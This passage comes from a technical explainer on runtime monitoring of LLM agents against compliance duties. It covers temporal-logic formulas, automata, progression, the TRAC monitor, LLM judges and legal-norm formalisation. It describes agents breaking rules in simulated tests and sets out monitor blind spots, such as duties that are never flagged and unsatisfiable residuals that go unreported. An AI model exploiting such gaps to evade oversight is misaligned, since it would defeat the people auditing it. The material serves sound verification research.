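But suppose the agent discloses the commission on Fund B and then orders Fund A. The formula is true, because a disclosure came before the order. After that first disclosure, the formula no longer restricts any order for any client. The propositions do not specify a fund or client, and LTLf has no variables to link a disclosure to the matching order.

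LTLf allows two workarounds. The firm could write a separate formula for every pair of client and product, but 5,000 clients and 200 products would require a million formulas, plus 5,000 more for each new product. Or the labelling code could compare the products and supply a proposition such as "product matches disclosure". This works, but it moves the most important part of the duty into code that a reader of the formula won't see.

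Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) states the connection directly. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2008), in *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties*, give every step $i$ a timestamp $\tau_i$ and let events carry values, so that $\mathit{order}(c,p)$ means that the agent orders product $p$ for client $c$. Variables range over clients and products, and some operators look into the past. D2 becomes

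$$\mathsf{G}\,\forall c\,\forall p.\ \mathit{order}(c,p) \rightarrow \mathsf{Once}\ \mathit{disclosed}(c,p),$$

where $\mathsf{Once}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds now or held at some earlier step. Because $c$ and $p$ appear on both sides, a disclosure about Fund B, or one made to another client, no longer licenses an order for Fund A.

A deadline requires only an interval on the operator. $\mathsf{Once}_I\,\varphi$ is true at step $i$ if $\varphi$ held at some step $j \leq i$ with $\tau_i - \tau_j \in I$. If timestamps count hours and a disclosure is valid for 24 of them, D2 reads

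$$\mathsf{G}\,\forall c\,\forall p.\ \mathit{order}(c,p) \rightarrow \mathsf{Once}_{[0,25)}\ \mathit{disclosed}(c,p).$$

The formula has 25 instead of 24 because the interval excludes its upper end. If the agent discloses Fund A's commission at hour 10, it may order the fund at hour 30, because only 20 hours have passed. An order at hour 40 needs a new disclosure.

The same device improves D3. Let $m$ identify the client's message and allow 48 hours for the handover:

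$$\mathsf{G}\,\forall c\,\forall m.\ \mathit{complaint}(c,m) \rightarrow \mathsf{F}_{[0,49)}\ \mathit{handover}(c,m).$$

Two complaints now need two handovers, or one that refers to both messages. The formula also no longer depends on where a trace or session ends, because the answer is final once the time has passed. Basin and colleagues' monitor requires a finite interval on every operator that looks forward. It accepts formulas that look back without limit, so D2 needs no deadline. They also assume that timestamps keep advancing, so in practice the log needs regular clock entries. Without them, a monitor that receives no events after a complaint can't detect that two days have passed.

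Precise formulas are of little use if the record lacks the events they mention. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* checks agents' recorded tool calls against rules of the same form as D2, such as one requiring approval before a destructive action. The recorded runs in AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, contain no approvals, so the rules amounted to a ban on risky actions. They flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks against an agent running GPT-4o, but also 36 of its 123 harmless runs. The paper's tighter rules, such as one requiring consent within the last 24 hours, need timestamps, which none of the three benchmarks it examined records.

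### Counts and averages

LTLf can count up to a number fixed in the formula. "At most two reminders" is

$$\neg\mathsf{F}\big(\mathit{reminder} \wedge \mathsf{X}\mathsf{F}(\mathit{reminder} \wedge \mathsf{X}\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{reminder})\big),$$

which rules out a third. It cannot express that the total number of reminders is even. The extension LDLf, which De Giacomo and colleagues also use, can do this because it adds regular expressions.

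Neither logic can express a limit on a rate, such as complaints in no more than 2% of the past 30 days' conversations, because it compares two counts that have no upper bound. MFOTL extended with aggregation operators, which compute counts and sums, can express it, and so can stream languages, which calculate running values from a log. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, the stream languages TeSSLa and RTLola handle numerical computation well but are weaker at matching arbitrary names across events, which D2 needs.

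Alternatively, the firm's infrastructure can write both counts into the record for the formula to compare. Winkler and colleagues describe a version of LTLf with linear arithmetic in which the rule would be $\mathsf{G}(50 \cdot \mathit{complaints} \leq \mathit{conversations})$. Checking the current numbers is trivial, but no algorithm can determine in every case whether some continuation of the trace could still satisfy a formula in this logic. The trace also has to cover all the firm's conversations, and the rule needs a minimum sample size; otherwise, a single complaint on the first morning would break it.

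### Translating policies automatically

A bank's conduct manual may contain hundreds of duties, which is a reason to have a language model write the formulas. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) defines a translator's accuracy as the probability that its output is logically equivalent to the formula the user intended, so a grammatically valid formula with a different meaning counts as an error. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that models mostly get the grammar right but get the meaning right much less often. It found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% in open-ended domains.

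In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 software requirements, five times each, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. First-try success ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2. But in *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), GPT-5.2 was wrong in 50% to 65% of cases, depending on the tier of the test set. The success rate evidently depends heavily on the test set.

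Some of the measured error also comes from the benchmarks. When people checked the English sentences for *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), they rewrote 29.3% of them, and the models' average success rose by 9 to 11 percentage points.

The kind of error matters more for duties than the overall error rate, because much of a conduct manual consists of permissions, exceptions and roles. In Newcomb and Ochoa's test, one of the worst results, 17% on the first try, came from a requirement that allowed a manual override except under two conditions. The models tended to write that the override is permitted whenever neither condition holds. This doesn't restrict what happens when one of them does hold, so the formula is true of the runs it should exclude. The models also had difficulty with requirements about who may do what.

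*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) found a mistake that bears directly on D1. GPT-4o, a much older model, translated only 49 of 112 aerospace requirements correctly although it identified 98.5% of the propositions, and in one example it read "unless" as a simple negation instead of "until". If a manual forbids recommendations "unless the agent has obtained a profile", the same mistake could produce

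$$\mathsf{G}(\neg\mathit{profile} \rightarrow \neg\mathit{recommendation}).$$

The label $\mathit{profile}$ holds only at the step where the agent obtains the profile, so Run A would violate this formula by recommending a fund one step later.

Legal text is even harder to translate into formulas. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief et al., 2026) has two models write four candidate formulas, computes runs on which the candidates disagree, asks a model which of those runs the text allows, and returns the answers for another attempt. The four first attempts had the same meaning for 86.7% of the inputs in a benchmark of robot instructions averaging nine words, but for only 25% of 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, which averaged 273 words.

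After refinement, human raters examined one violating run for each of 106 formulas and agreed that 89 of the runs broke the law. The raters were told to be cautious, so some of the other 17 formulas may be correct. But the test also overstates the system's accuracy, because it can't reveal breaches that a formula fails to catch. One section requires drivers to act "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit", and the system translated this as $\mathsf{F}$, "eventually". Saha and colleagues present the result as a success, yet the formula omits the required speed and accepts any delay that ends before the trace does.

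### Who checks the translation

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, automate much of the checking. Their system translates an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent into Cedar, a language for access rules. A program looks for syntax errors, contradictions and rules without effect, and a language model then judges whether the rules match the original text. They report that the Cedar translation covers more of the policy than an earlier hand-coded version, which implemented 23 of the rules.

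However, coverage is a weak test of whether the rules preserve the policy's meaning. On the benchmark's ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. These blocks may reflect real breaches of a strict policy, but a faulty translation that blocked every change would have scored even higher. Cedar does not track earlier requests, so Mondl and colleagues leave duties about order, such as D1 and D2, to future work. *VIGIL* (2026) addresses this gap with a policy language that keeps the form of an access rule but adds conditions on the whole run.

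*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) holds whoever writes the formal policy separately responsible for its correctness, since enforcement cannot restore a condition that the translation left out. Newcomb and Ochoa think a reviewer would need at least some familiarity with temporal logic to tell a correct formula from a merely plausible one. Few compliance officers have it, and training may not be enough. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues surveyed people over three years and found mistakes even among experts (*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, 2024).

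Saha and colleagues' method suggests a way to consult people who know the duty but not the logic. When two candidate formulas differ, software can produce a short run that satisfies one and violates the other. For the two versions of until in D1, that run is the one with the client who asked only about opening hours. A compliance officer can say whether the agent did anything wrong in that run without seeing a formula.

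Sometimes the officer will have to decide something the text leaves open. Saha and colleagues found benchmark instructions of the form "first go to A, then proceed to B and stay there", which don't settle whether the agent may visit B before A. The benchmark's answers allowed it, but Saha and colleagues think the word "first" rules it out. A firm whose manual requires the agent to "first explain the risks, then recommend" has to choose between the same two readings. If the agent recommends a fund, explains the risks and then repeats the recommendation, it has broken the duty only under the stricter reading.

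## Building a monitor from a formula

A formula such as D1 describes complete runs, but a monitor has to output a verdict after every step, based only on the run so far. To build the monitor, engineers can either compile the formula into a finite automaton before the run begins or rewrite the formula at each step, a technique called progression.

### Automata for D1 and D3

A deterministic finite automaton has a fixed set of states and is in exactly one of them at any time. The labels at each step determine the next state. Some states are accepting, and a run that ends in one satisfies the formula. D1 (no recommendation before the client's profile) needs three states, and D3 (every complaint leads to a handover) needs two.

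| Duty | State | Situation | Accepting | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | waiting (start) | no profile and no recommendation yet | yes | "safe" on a profile; "broken" on a recommendation without a profile; otherwise "waiting" |
| D1 | safe | the profile came in time | yes | always "safe" |
| D1 | broken | a recommendation came first | no | always "broken" |
| D3 | settled (start) | no complaint is open | yes | "open" on a complaint without a handover; otherwise "settled" |
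| D3 | open | a complaint awaits a handover | no | "settled" on a handover; otherwise "open" |

The two short runs used earlier both start with an empty step. Run A then has a profile, a recommendation, a complaint and a handover, while Run B has a recommendation, a profile, a complaint and an order. In Run A, the automaton for D1 moves from "waiting" to "safe" at step 2 and stays there. In Run B, it moves to "broken" at step 2, and the profile at step 3 can't undo this. The automaton for D3 enters "open" at step 4 of both runs. Run A's handover returns it to "settled", but Run B ends with the complaint still open. The monitor stores only the current state, so a long conversation takes no more memory than a short one.

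Larger formulas need a systematic construction. De Giacomo and colleagues use a function that unfolds the temporal operators by one step and returns what remains to be checked afterwards. Each state of their automaton is a set of subformulas that the rest of the run must satisfy. A formula with $n$ subformulas has at most $2^n$ such sets. The result may still offer several next states for the same labels, and removing this ambiguity can cost a second exponential, so the deterministic automaton may need on the order of

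$$2^{2^n}$$

states. With ten subformulas there are at most 1,024 sets, but the bound on the deterministic automaton is a number with 309 digits. De Giacomo and colleagues note that such growth is uncommon in practice, especially after software merges the states that behave alike. An earlier version of the construction appears in a technical report by De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2014), *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring*. It works on finite traces directly, whereas earlier methods first built a Büchi automaton, a machine for endless runs.

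Combining duties into one automaton also increases its size. Suppose a firm has 20 duties of the same form as D3, each for a different kind of request. One automaton for all of them needs $2^{20}$ states, or about a million, because it has to track which kinds of request are open. Twenty separate automata need only 40 states in total.

### Four verdicts

An accepting state shows that the run would comply if it stopped now. A verdict also takes into account how the run might continue.

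| Verdict | The run so far | Its possible continuations |
|---|---|---|
| permanently satisfied | satisfies the formula | all satisfy it |
| temporarily satisfied | satisfies the formula | at least one violates it |
| temporarily violated | violates the formula | at least one satisfies it |
| permanently violated | violates the formula | all violate it |

Software can work out the verdict for each state before the run starts. An accepting state means "temporarily satisfied" if some path leads from it to a non-accepting state, and "permanently satisfied" if none does. A non-accepting state means "temporarily violated" if some path leads to an accepting one, and "permanently violated" otherwise. During the run, the monitor only looks up the verdict for its current state.

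| Step | Run A, D1 | Run A, D3 | Run B, D1 | Run B, D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied |
| 2 | permanently satisfied | temporarily satisfied | permanently violated | temporarily satisfied |
| 3 | permanently satisfied | temporarily satisfied | permanently violated | temporarily satisfied |
| 4 | permanently satisfied | temporarily violated | permanently violated | temporarily violated |
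| 5 | permanently satisfied | temporarily satisfied | permanently violated | temporarily violated |

D3 gets no permanent verdict in either run, or in any other run, while the session is open. If the next step after a run $w$ is a handover, the extended run satisfies D3, because the handover answers every complaint in $w$. If the next step is a complaint without a handover, the extended run violates D3. Both continuations are always possible. As De Giacomo and colleagues point out, a verdict also becomes final when the run ends, since no continuation remains. In Run B, the violation of D3 therefore becomes final only when the monitor receives a signal from outside the formula that the session is over.

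The version of D3 with a recorded $\mathit{close}$ event forbids the session to close while a complaint is open, so its monitor reports a permanent violation as soon as that happens. Until then it reports "temporarily satisfied", whether or not a complaint is waiting. As Winkler and colleagues explain, a safety property never receives the verdict "temporarily violated", because no later event can repair a violation. A supervisor who wants a list of open complaints therefore needs the original D3, while an auditor who wants to identify definite breaches needs the version with $\mathit{close}$. Both monitors are small enough to run side by side.

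Separate monitors can miss conflicts between duties, however. Suppose the firm also promises that once a client objects to human involvement, it will never hand the conversation over:

$$\mathsf{G}(\mathit{objection} \rightarrow \mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{handover}).$$

Suppose a client complains and then objects to human involvement. D3 is temporarily violated, since a handover would repair it, and the new promise is temporarily satisfied. But no continuation can satisfy both, so a monitor for the two formulas together reports a permanent violation as soon as the client objects, even though somebody could still decide which duty should take priority.

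### Monitorability on endless runs

Many monitors still use linear temporal logic in its original form, which is defined over infinite runs, and they usually have three verdicts. The verdict is "satisfied" if every infinite continuation of the observed steps satisfies the formula, "violated" if every one violates it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. This works well for D1, since the first profile or recommendation determines the verdict.

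The verdict on D3 is always inconclusive. After any finite beginning, the agent might hand over every complaint from then on, or the client might make one more complaint that nobody ever passes on. A formula is monitorable in the usual sense if, after every finite beginning, some further steps could still produce a conclusive verdict. D3 is not monitorable, because no finite sequence of steps produces a conclusive verdict.

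By contrast, Winkler and colleagues describe every LTLf formula as monitorable with the four verdicts. Exactly one of the four applies after every finite run, and an algorithm can compute it. But "monitorable" can't mean here that a permanent verdict is always reachable, since D3 is an LTLf formula. The verdict "temporarily violated" is useful to a firm whose agent has just received a complaint, whereas the three-valued monitor gives the same verdict before the complaint, after it and after the handover.

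### Progression

Progression splits a formula into what must hold now and what must hold in the rest of the run. A program evaluates the first part against the current labels and keeps the second as the residual formula. For three of the operators, the rules are

$$\mathrm{prg}(\varphi\,\mathsf{W}\,\psi) = \mathrm{prg}(\psi) \vee \big(\mathrm{prg}(\varphi) \wedge (\varphi\,\mathsf{W}\,\psi)\big),$$

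$$\mathrm{prg}(\mathsf{F}\varphi) = \mathrm{prg}(\varphi) \vee \mathsf{F}\varphi, \qquad \mathrm{prg}(\mathsf{G}\varphi) = \mathrm{prg}(\varphi) \wedge \mathsf{G}\varphi.$$

A single proposition becomes true if it is among the current labels and false if it is not.

At step 1 of Run B no label holds. In D1, $\mathit{profile}$ becomes false and $\neg\mathit{recommendation}$ becomes true, so the result is $\mathit{false} \vee (\mathit{true} \wedge \text{D1})$, which simplifies to D1. At step 2 the agent makes a recommendation, so D1 becomes $\mathit{false} \vee (\mathit{false} \wedge \text{D1})$, which is false. D3 doesn't change until the complaint at step 4, which adds a debt to it. Here is the whole run.

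| Step | Labels in Run B | What remains of D1 | What remains of D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | D1 | D3 |
| 2 | recommendation | false | D3 |
| 3 | profile | false | D3 |
| 4 | complaint | false | $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{handover} \wedge \text{D3}$ |
| 5 | order | false | $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{handover} \wedge \text{D3}$ |

In Run A, the profile at step 2 turns D1 into true, and the handover at step 5 turns $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{handover} \wedge \text{D3}$ back into D3. D1 thus has three possible residual formulas and D3 has two, matching the number of states in their automata. This correspondence holds in general, and progression builds only the states that the run reaches, one at a time.

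Winkler and colleagues obtain the four verdicts by progressing the formula twice at every step, once as if the run ended there and once as if it continued. At step 4 of Run B, $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{handover}$ becomes false if the run ends, so D3 is currently violated. The program then checks whether any continuation could satisfy the residual formula. A handover would, so the violation is temporary. If the formula is currently satisfied, the program instead checks whether any continuation could violate the residual formula. Winkler and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the correct verdict at every step.

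Progression needs no preparation, but a single step can double the length of the formula, so without simplification the length may grow exponentially with the length of the run. Answering the question about continuations can also take a lot of computation. As practical advantages, Alamdari and colleagues point out that a firm can add or remove a duty without recompiling anything, that the program can report which duty failed, and that people can read the residual formula. After step 4, that formula means in effect that the agent still owes the client a handover.

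### Which method is faster

In September 2026, Winkler and colleagues tested both methods and a combined one, which starts with progression and switches to the automaton once a parallel process has finished building it. The first of their two problem collections had 4,471 pairs of a formula and a 500-step trace, with formulas from a competition for software that designs systems automatically. The second had 3,637 pairs based on event logs of real business processes. For each log, a program found ordering rules that the process tended to follow, and the monitor had to check all of them as one large formula. Each monitor had a three-minute limit per pair.

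The process collection is the closer model for a firm's conduct manual. Of its 3,637 pairs, the automaton method finished 2,621 with either of two construction tools, progression finished 3,535, and the combined method finished 3,577. Progression finished about 35% more pairs than the automaton method. Across both collections, progression finished 18% more than the automaton method, and the combined method finished about 30% more.

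When the automaton method failed, it almost always ran out of time during construction. When both methods succeeded, the automaton method was about twice as fast as progression. In the process collection, the median time for a whole trace was 0.01 seconds for the automaton method with the faster construction tool, 0.19 seconds for progression and 0.11 seconds for the combined method. In the competition collection, progression did better on formulas with more than about 1,000 symbols or 80 propositions. Every trace that only the automaton method finished ended in a permanent verdict. Winkler and colleagues suspect that progression failed on these traces because the tool that tests continuations finds a possible continuation more easily than it proves that none exists.

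The gap was wider for formulas with arithmetic, although this test had only 36 problems. Progression solved 32, while an automaton method written for the comparison solved 19 and an older automaton tool solved 10. Winkler and colleagues also identify classes of such formulas for which progression always finishes. The rule that complaints must not exceed 2% of conversations belongs to one of these classes, because it is a safety property and contains no arithmetic that would make the test for a future violation undecidable.

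For D1 and D3 alone, any of these monitors is far faster than the language model it checks. Speed matters when a firm combines hundreds of duties into one formula to detect conflicts.

### TRAC

Alamdari and colleagues built their system for checking language models, TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), on progression. It starts with a formula and an empty list of evidence, which they call the witness, and repeats these operations at each step:

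1. Pass the next input to the agent and record its output.
2. Ask the labeller which propositions hold, given the run so far.
3. Progress the formula with these propositions.
4. If the formula has changed, add the step, its labels and the new formula to the witness.
5. Report "violated" if the formula is now false, "satisfied" if it is true, and "not violated or satisfied yet" otherwise.

For D1 on Run B, the witness would contain only step 2, including the text of the premature recommendation. A compliance officer could check the finding without reading the rest of the conversation.

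The soundness theorem covers both final answers. Given a perfect labeller, no continuation can satisfy the formula after "violated", and none can violate it after "satisfied". The theorem does not guarantee that TRAC gives a final answer as soon as one is justified. TRAC checks whether the residual formula has become true or false, but it doesn't test whether any continuation could satisfy it. After the complaint and the objection in the example above, the residual contains

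$$\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{handover} \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{handover},$$

which no run can satisfy. TRAC would go on reporting "not violated or satisfied yet" unless a handover took place. Alamdari and colleagues cite earlier researchers' view that such cases seldom occur in real specifications. That is plausible for a single rule, but less so for a set of duties that a firm has collected from several statutes and manuals.

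TRAC also uses the three verdicts for endless runs. Alamdari and colleagues give the introductory example of a rule that a firm must eventually pay every valid invoice it receives. This rule has the same form as D3, so TRAC can never report a violation of it, however old the invoice is. An auditor would have to notice the unpaid invoice in the residual formula. The rules in the paper's auditing experiments don't have this problem, because each is a prohibition, an order of events or a requirement with a fixed number of steps, and a breach of any of these can be detected at a definite step.

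The variant that resets after a violation limits the damage from labelling errors, but as published it also resets after the formula is satisfied, which can make it report false violations. In Run A, the profile at step 2 satisfies D1, so the monitor restarts with the full formula and counts the recommendation at step 3 as a violation, although the agent did everything correctly. A firm can prevent this by having the labeller repeat "profile" at every step after the agent has obtained it, or by resetting only after violations.

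### Language models as judges

Alamdari and colleagues tested the resetting variant on logs from three simulated environments, in which the agents knew the rules but sometimes broke them. In the delivery problem, an agent had to move 20 packages with one truck under 27 rules, including one that package 2 must arrive before package 1. The cooking game had four rules, including one that the agent may take the knife only if it cuts something within the next four steps. The science environment had five rules, one of which has the same form as D1: the agent must measure a substance's temperature before putting the substance in a box.

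The competing auditors were language models that judged the logs directly. One version received only the log and the rules, another also received examples of compliance and violation, and a third received the examples plus the correct propositions for every step. The score was

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \mathrm{precision} \cdot \mathrm{recall}}{\mathrm{precision} + \mathrm{recall}},$$

where precision is the share of an auditor's findings that are correct and recall is the share of the true findings that it makes. An auditor with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5 scores about 0.62. On this measure, as mentioned earlier, TRAC with a language model as labeller did better than the judges.

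Giving the judges the correct propositions did not reliably improve their scores, which suggests that they had more trouble connecting events across steps than recognising them.

The labellers' accuracy varied more than the paper's phrase "highly effective" suggests. It was 98% to 99% in the science environment and 87% to 99% in the cooking game, but only 77% to 79% in the delivery problem. A larger model would probably not have helped with the delivery problem, since all six models tested, from a small Qwen model to Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored within that range. One likely cause is that some delivery propositions, such as whether a loading area is free, depend on earlier steps, while the labelling prompt was about the current action.

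In the tests on artificial logs, each step named a random animal, shape, colour and number. Half of the logs obeyed the rule, so guessing would score 50%. Alamdari and colleagues varied the gap between two events, the number of rules (from 1 to 20) and the number of objects described at each step. More rules and more objects lowered accuracy much as longer gaps did. Frontier models got worse mainly on the complex rule, which branched into 16 alternative sequences. Rewording the rules more precisely, or adding the formula itself, did not reliably improve accuracy.

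The test with several rules is relevant to a compliance department. Checking 20 duties at once is harder for a judge than checking one. TRAC, however, progresses each formula separately, so if the labels are correct, it makes no more mistakes with 20 duties than with one.

Alamdari and colleagues also describe limits that better models would not remove. It can be hard to determine in advance every proposition that needs a label, and some aspects of compliance are not temporal patterns. Whoever writes the formula chooses what to monitor and whose interests come first. A monitor can be used to check compliance with a malicious rule, and a company that trusts its monitor too much may deploy an unsafe system. They add that audits produce accountability only if institutions act on the findings.

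### Predicting and preventing violations

The four verdicts depend on which continuations are possible, regardless of how likely each one is. D1 is "temporarily satisfied" at the start of every run, whether the agent is about to request the profile or recommend a fund. The extended system, TRAC with prediction and intervention, estimates how likely a violation is in the next few steps. It samples several continuations from the agent's model, runs the monitor on each, and uses the share that contain a violation as the estimated risk. If this reaches a chosen threshold, the system intervenes before the agent acts.

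Suppose the adviser agent has not yet obtained a profile, and the system samples ten continuations of three steps. In four of them the agent recommends a fund first, so the estimated risk is 0.4. With a threshold of 0.3, the system would intervene. Alamdari and colleagues tested three ways of doing so:

- **Resampling.** The system generates five outputs and chooses the one with the fewest predicted violations.
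- **Prompting.** It adds the residual formula to the prompt in ordinary language and tells the model to double-check its response.
- **Substitution.** It takes the next output from a second copy of the model, which has instructions to obey the rules but no instructions to complete the task.

Alamdari and colleagues ran each method 40 times in simplified versions of the same environments, looking three steps ahead. For every combination of model and environment, at least one method lowered the rate of violations, and the agents' task performance did not fall significantly. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that any one method always helps, so a firm would have to test which of them works for its own agent. They also chose models that were capable enough for the tasks but still broke the rules fairly often, so the benefit may be smaller for a model that breaks them less often.

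The prediction assumes that no new input arrives during the sampled steps. This assumption is reasonable while an agent works through tool calls, but less so in a conversation, where the client's next message may change what the agent does. Sampling also requires many more model calls, since ten continuations of three steps add 30 outputs to every step of the run. For D3, the method needs the version with the $\mathit{close}$ event, because the original never counts as violated, so its estimated risk would always be zero.

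An intervention doesn't guarantee compliance. All five resampled outputs may break a rule, and the algorithm accepts an output from the second copy of the model without checking it first. If that output recommends a fund before the agent has the client's profile, the monitor reports the violation only after the client has received the recommendation.

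## Exceptions, permissions and duties that arise from a breach

Under D6, the agent must never send client data outside the firm, and if it does, it must tell the client. The second requirement is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that arises because another duty was broken. The obvious way of writing D6 in temporal logic loses it.

### D6 as a single formula

Let $\mathit{sent}$ mean that client data leaves the firm and $\mathit{told}$ that the agent tells the client about it. Joining the two halves gives

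$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{sent} \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}(\mathit{sent} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{told}).$$

A run that satisfies the first half has no step where $\mathit{sent}$ holds, so the second half is automatically true. The whole formula is therefore equivalent to $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{sent}$. Suppose two agents each email a client's file to an outside address. One tells the client a minute later and the other never does. The monitor reports the same permanent violation for both as soon as the email goes out.

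A separate monitor for each half would distinguish the two runs, because the second half on its own accepts a remedied leak and rejects an unremedied one.

### Constraints about other constraints

De Giacomo and colleagues proposed a more general solution in their 2014 report and developed it in 2022. They write metaconstraints, which are formulas about the verdicts on other formulas. A compensation metaconstraint requires a second formula $\psi$ to hold after a duty $\varphi$ is permanently violated.

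In LDLf, which adds regular expressions to LTLf, $\langle\rho\rangle\psi$ means that some stretch of the run, starting here, matches the expression $\rho$ and that $\psi$ holds from the point where the stretch ends. Software builds the automaton for $\varphi$, picks out the states in which $\varphi$ is permanently violated, and converts the paths to those states into a regular expression. For $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{sent}$, the expression is

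$$(\neg\mathit{sent})^*;\ \mathit{sent};\ \mathit{true}^*,$$

which describes any number of steps without a leak, then a leak, then anything at all. The metaconstraint for D6 becomes

$$\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{sent} \rightarrow \langle(\neg\mathit{sent})^*;\mathit{sent};\mathit{true}^*\rangle\,\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{told}.$$

De Giacomo and colleagues also give a simpler version, which for D6 would be $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{sent} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{told}$. The longer formula is better because the simpler one accepts a notice given before the leak, perhaps about an incident in an earlier session. Here are the verdicts on an invented run with two leaks.

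| Step | Event | $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{sent}$ | Metaconstraint | $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{sent} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{told})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads the profile | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied |
| 2 | emails a client file outside | permanently violated | temporarily violated | temporarily violated |
| 3 | places an order | permanently violated | temporarily violated | temporarily violated |
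| 4 | tells the client | permanently violated | permanently satisfied | temporarily satisfied |
| 5 | emails another file outside | permanently violated | permanently satisfied | temporarily violated |

The metaconstraint handles the first leak as intended but misses the second. A formula can become permanently violated only once, and by step 5 the agent has already given a notice after that violation. A firm that wants a new notice after each leak should combine the prohibition with the formula in the last column, which is ordinary LTLf.

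Metaconstraints are more useful when no single label marks the breach. An agent breaks D1 by making a recommendation without first obtaining a profile. If the firm wants a supervisor to review every client relationship that began this way, the software can derive the description of such runs from D1, so nobody has to write it by hand.

The same method can make one duty depend on the current state of another. Suppose the agent may not place orders while a complaint is open, which is when D3 is temporarily violated. The metaconstraint is

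$$[\mathit{re}_{D3}](\neg\mathit{order} \vee \mathit{end}),$$

where $\mathit{re}_{D3}$ describes the runs that leave D3 in that state, the square brackets mean "after every stretch that matches", and $\mathit{end}$ allows the run to stop there. If a client complains at step 4 and the agent places an order at step 5, the monitor reports a permanent violation of this rule, although the agent could still repair D3 with a handover.

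### Governatori's objection

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, doubts that temporal logic can represent legal norms at all. His example is a fictional Privacy Act, modelled on Australian privacy law, with three sections:

1. Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence.
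3. Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

An organisation without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses the collection of the personal information. But the organisation never had permission to collect it, so collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all of them agreed.

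Formalising the Act requires a way to write "permitted", which deontic logic usually treats as the absence of a contrary obligation. If a lasting prohibition of $A$ is $\mathsf{G}\,\neg A$, its absence is $\neg\mathsf{G}\,\neg A$, which is equivalent to $\mathsf{F}A$, so "$A$ is permitted" ends up meaning "$A$ will happen". The formalisation also adds an operator $\otimes$ for compensation. The formula $\varphi \otimes \psi$ is true if $\varphi$ always holds, or if $\varphi$ fails at some step and $\psi$ holds at that step or later.

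Let $A$ stand for collecting personal information, $B$ for destroying it unread, $C$ for a court order and $D$ for collecting medical information. In the example, $A$ and $D$ hold at step 1, $B$ holds at step 2 and $C$ never holds.

| Norm | Governatori's formula | Why the run satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting personal information is forbidden without an order, but destruction compensates | $\neg C \rightarrow (\neg A \otimes B)$ | $B$ follows $A$ |
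| A court order permits collecting personal information | $C \rightarrow \mathsf{F}A$ | there is no order |
| If personal collection is forbidden, so is medical | $\mathsf{G}\,\neg A \rightarrow \mathsf{G}\,\neg D$ | $A$ happened, so the condition is false |
| If personal collection is permitted, so is medical | $\mathsf{F}A \rightarrow \mathsf{F}D$ | both happened |

All four formulas are true, so the formalisation classifies an illegal run as compliant. *No Time for Compliance* (Governatori and Hashmi, 2015) extended the objection to software that checks business processes.

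Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the fault lies in the translation. An action can be permitted and never happen, so $\mathsf{F}A$ was never a suitable formula for a permission. They describe the violating runs of the same Act in standard temporal logic:

$$\mathsf{F}\big(\neg C \wedge (D \vee (A \wedge \neg\mathsf{F}B))\big).$$

A run breaks the Act if, at some step without a court order, someone collects medical information, or collects personal information that nobody later destroys. The organisation in the example satisfies $\neg C \wedge D$ at step 1, so the formula correctly identifies a violation. Alechina and colleagues give two more formulas, one for fully compliant runs and one for runs with a remedied breach. Every run satisfies exactly one of the three.

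The same division works for D6:

- clean runs: $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{sent}$
- remedied runs: $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{sent} \wedge \mathsf{G}(\mathit{sent} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{told})$
- unremedied runs: $\mathsf{F}(\mathit{sent} \wedge \neg\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{told})$

The reply argues convincingly that temporal logic can separate legal runs from illegal ones, which is all a monitor has to do. Governatori had conceded that his example defeats only one formalisation. But he considered it useless to work out the legal runs first and derive formulas from them, partly because a system would always pass a check derived from its own runs. This criticism doesn't apply to the formulas in the reply, which come from the Act and can catch a run that nobody foresaw.

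His other reason, that people must first do the legal reasoning themselves, is stronger. Section 3 of the Act refers to a permission, which Alechina and colleagues replaced with the court order that creates it. Suppose the legislature later allows organisations to collect personal information with the person's consent. The wording of section 3 would stay the same, but its formula would be wrong, and someone would have to notice the error. The dispute continued after the reply. ACSW's *Professor Guido Governatori*, an undated talk abstract whose biography mentions a 2017 award, repeats the claim that temporal logic is unsuitable for real norms.

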